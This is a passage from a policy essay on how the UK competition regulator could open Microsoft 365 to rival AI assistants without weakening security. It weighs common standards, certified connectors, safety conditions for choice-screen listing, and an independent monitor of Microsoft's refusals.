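Most of the argument about safety will therefore happen earlier, when the CMA writes the rules and has to consider whether each one is proportionate. The CMA's *Investigation Notice* already describes Microsoft's products as one environment in which organisations work "effectively, securely and at scale". Microsoft could use that description to argue that separating the products would make them less secure.

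### Opening access without losing the safeguards

Microsoft told the CMA that the points where outside products connect to its own "balance security and interoperability". Microsoft currently decides how to strike that balance. Four designs would take away some of that control, but each would still leave Microsoft some room to keep rivals out.

#### One standard for everyone

A regulator could require every assistant that reads a firm's files, including Copilot, to meet the same security standard. The anonymous provider similarly asks for sign-in, permissions and security that are "functionally equivalent" for rivals and Copilot. A firm could then replace Copilot without wondering which protections it was giving up.

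Microsoft could misuse the standard by writing it around its own product. For example, a rule that data must never leave the Microsoft 365 boundary sounds like a safeguard, but only Microsoft could easily comply with it. Microsoft could also change the requirements often, so that rivals were always catching up. Kirkwood and colleagues describe control over interfaces as a power to set rules for other firms, which can do harm without any single act a regulator could point to. They propose that Microsoft give advance notice of important changes and apply them without discrimination.

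A simple way to test the standard is to apply it to Copilot. If Microsoft wanted to exclude a rival for failing to recognise labels on Teams meetings, it would have to explain why it had allowed Copilot to do the same.

A requirement to give competitors equal access can also preserve dangerous kinds of access. In 2009 Microsoft agreed with the European Commission to give makers of security software the same access to Windows that its own security products had, which was deep inside the operating system. In July 2024 a faulty update from one of those makers, CrowdStrike, crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. A Microsoft spokesman told The Wall Street Journal that the agreement prevented the company from closing off Windows as Apple had closed off its own system. But the agreement required only that access be equal, so Microsoft could have moved its own products and everyone else's to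 a safer part of the system. After the crash it began to build a way of doing so.

#### Certified connectors

A regulator could have an independent body certify the connectors through which assistants reach a customer's files, instead of judging whole assistants. The certificate might allow one connector to read documents and another to send email as well. The engineering firm's IT manager would then not have to interpret a long list of permissions.

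A host that runs the approval process can disadvantage rivals, most obviously by delaying them. If approval takes six weeks and a rival releases a new version every four, customers never have the rival's latest version, while Copilot's updates arrive at once. Fees can also hurt rivals, especially small ones. A certificate that costs £100,000 a year comes to £2 per customer for a provider with 50,000 customers and £200 for one with 500. Automatic approval after a deadline would reduce the delays but would also let some unsafe connectors through.

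A certified connector may still serve a poorly tested assistant, because the certificate would show that the connector opens only the right files, but not how the lab tested the model that reads them.

#### Safety conditions for a place on the list

A choice screen could be limited to assistants whose labs follow certain safety practices. This is the only one of the four designs aimed at the labs. It would give a lab a commercial reason to keep a practice that customers can't see, such as testing for dangerous abilities before release.

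It is hard to choose the condition for appearing on the screen. Among the nine labs in the Future of Life Institute's index, requiring a published safety framework would admit xAI and exclude Mistral, though both received an F overall. Requiring at least a C would leave only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The screen would then list three large American companies, and a newcomer could not qualify until someone had graded it.

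A host's owner would lobby for conditions that it already meets and its rivals don't. It could also call for a long record of safe operation, which no new company can have. If the owner administered the list, it could raise a safety objection to a rival just before customers had to choose. The authority would have to set the conditions itself, but competition authorities have little experience of judging tests for weapons risks. The CMA may find it easier to require labs to disclose their practices on the screen, because one purpose of its new powers is to give users the information they need.

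The reward for complying might also be too small. If a choice screen leads only one or two users in a hundred to switch assistants, few labs will add a month to their testing to appear on it. A similar condition in public-sector contracts, where a single decision can cover hundreds of thousands of staff, would give them a stronger reason to comply.

#### An independent monitor

An outside monitor could check whether the host's security reasons are genuine by testing Copilot and a rival side by side and by collecting every request the host refuses. If Microsoft refused 40 of 100 requests from rivals on security grounds but only two of 100 similar requests from its own teams, it would need to explain the difference.

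The monitor would depend on Microsoft for most of its information, and Microsoft could send it too many documents to review, answer slowly, or describe a commercial choice in technical language that few outsiders could challenge. Regulators have missed simpler problems, such as the browser choice screen failing to appear for more than a year. The monitor would also need the power to decide quickly, because a rival that wins its complaint after 18 months may already have lost the customer.

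Some refusals will be hard to judge even with full information. A newly discovered flaw may justify shutting off every outside agent within an hour, and few people would want Microsoft to wait for permission. The monitor could let the company act first, then require it to explain why within a few days, restore access once it has fixed the flaw, and apply the same cut-off to Copilot if Copilot shares the weakness.
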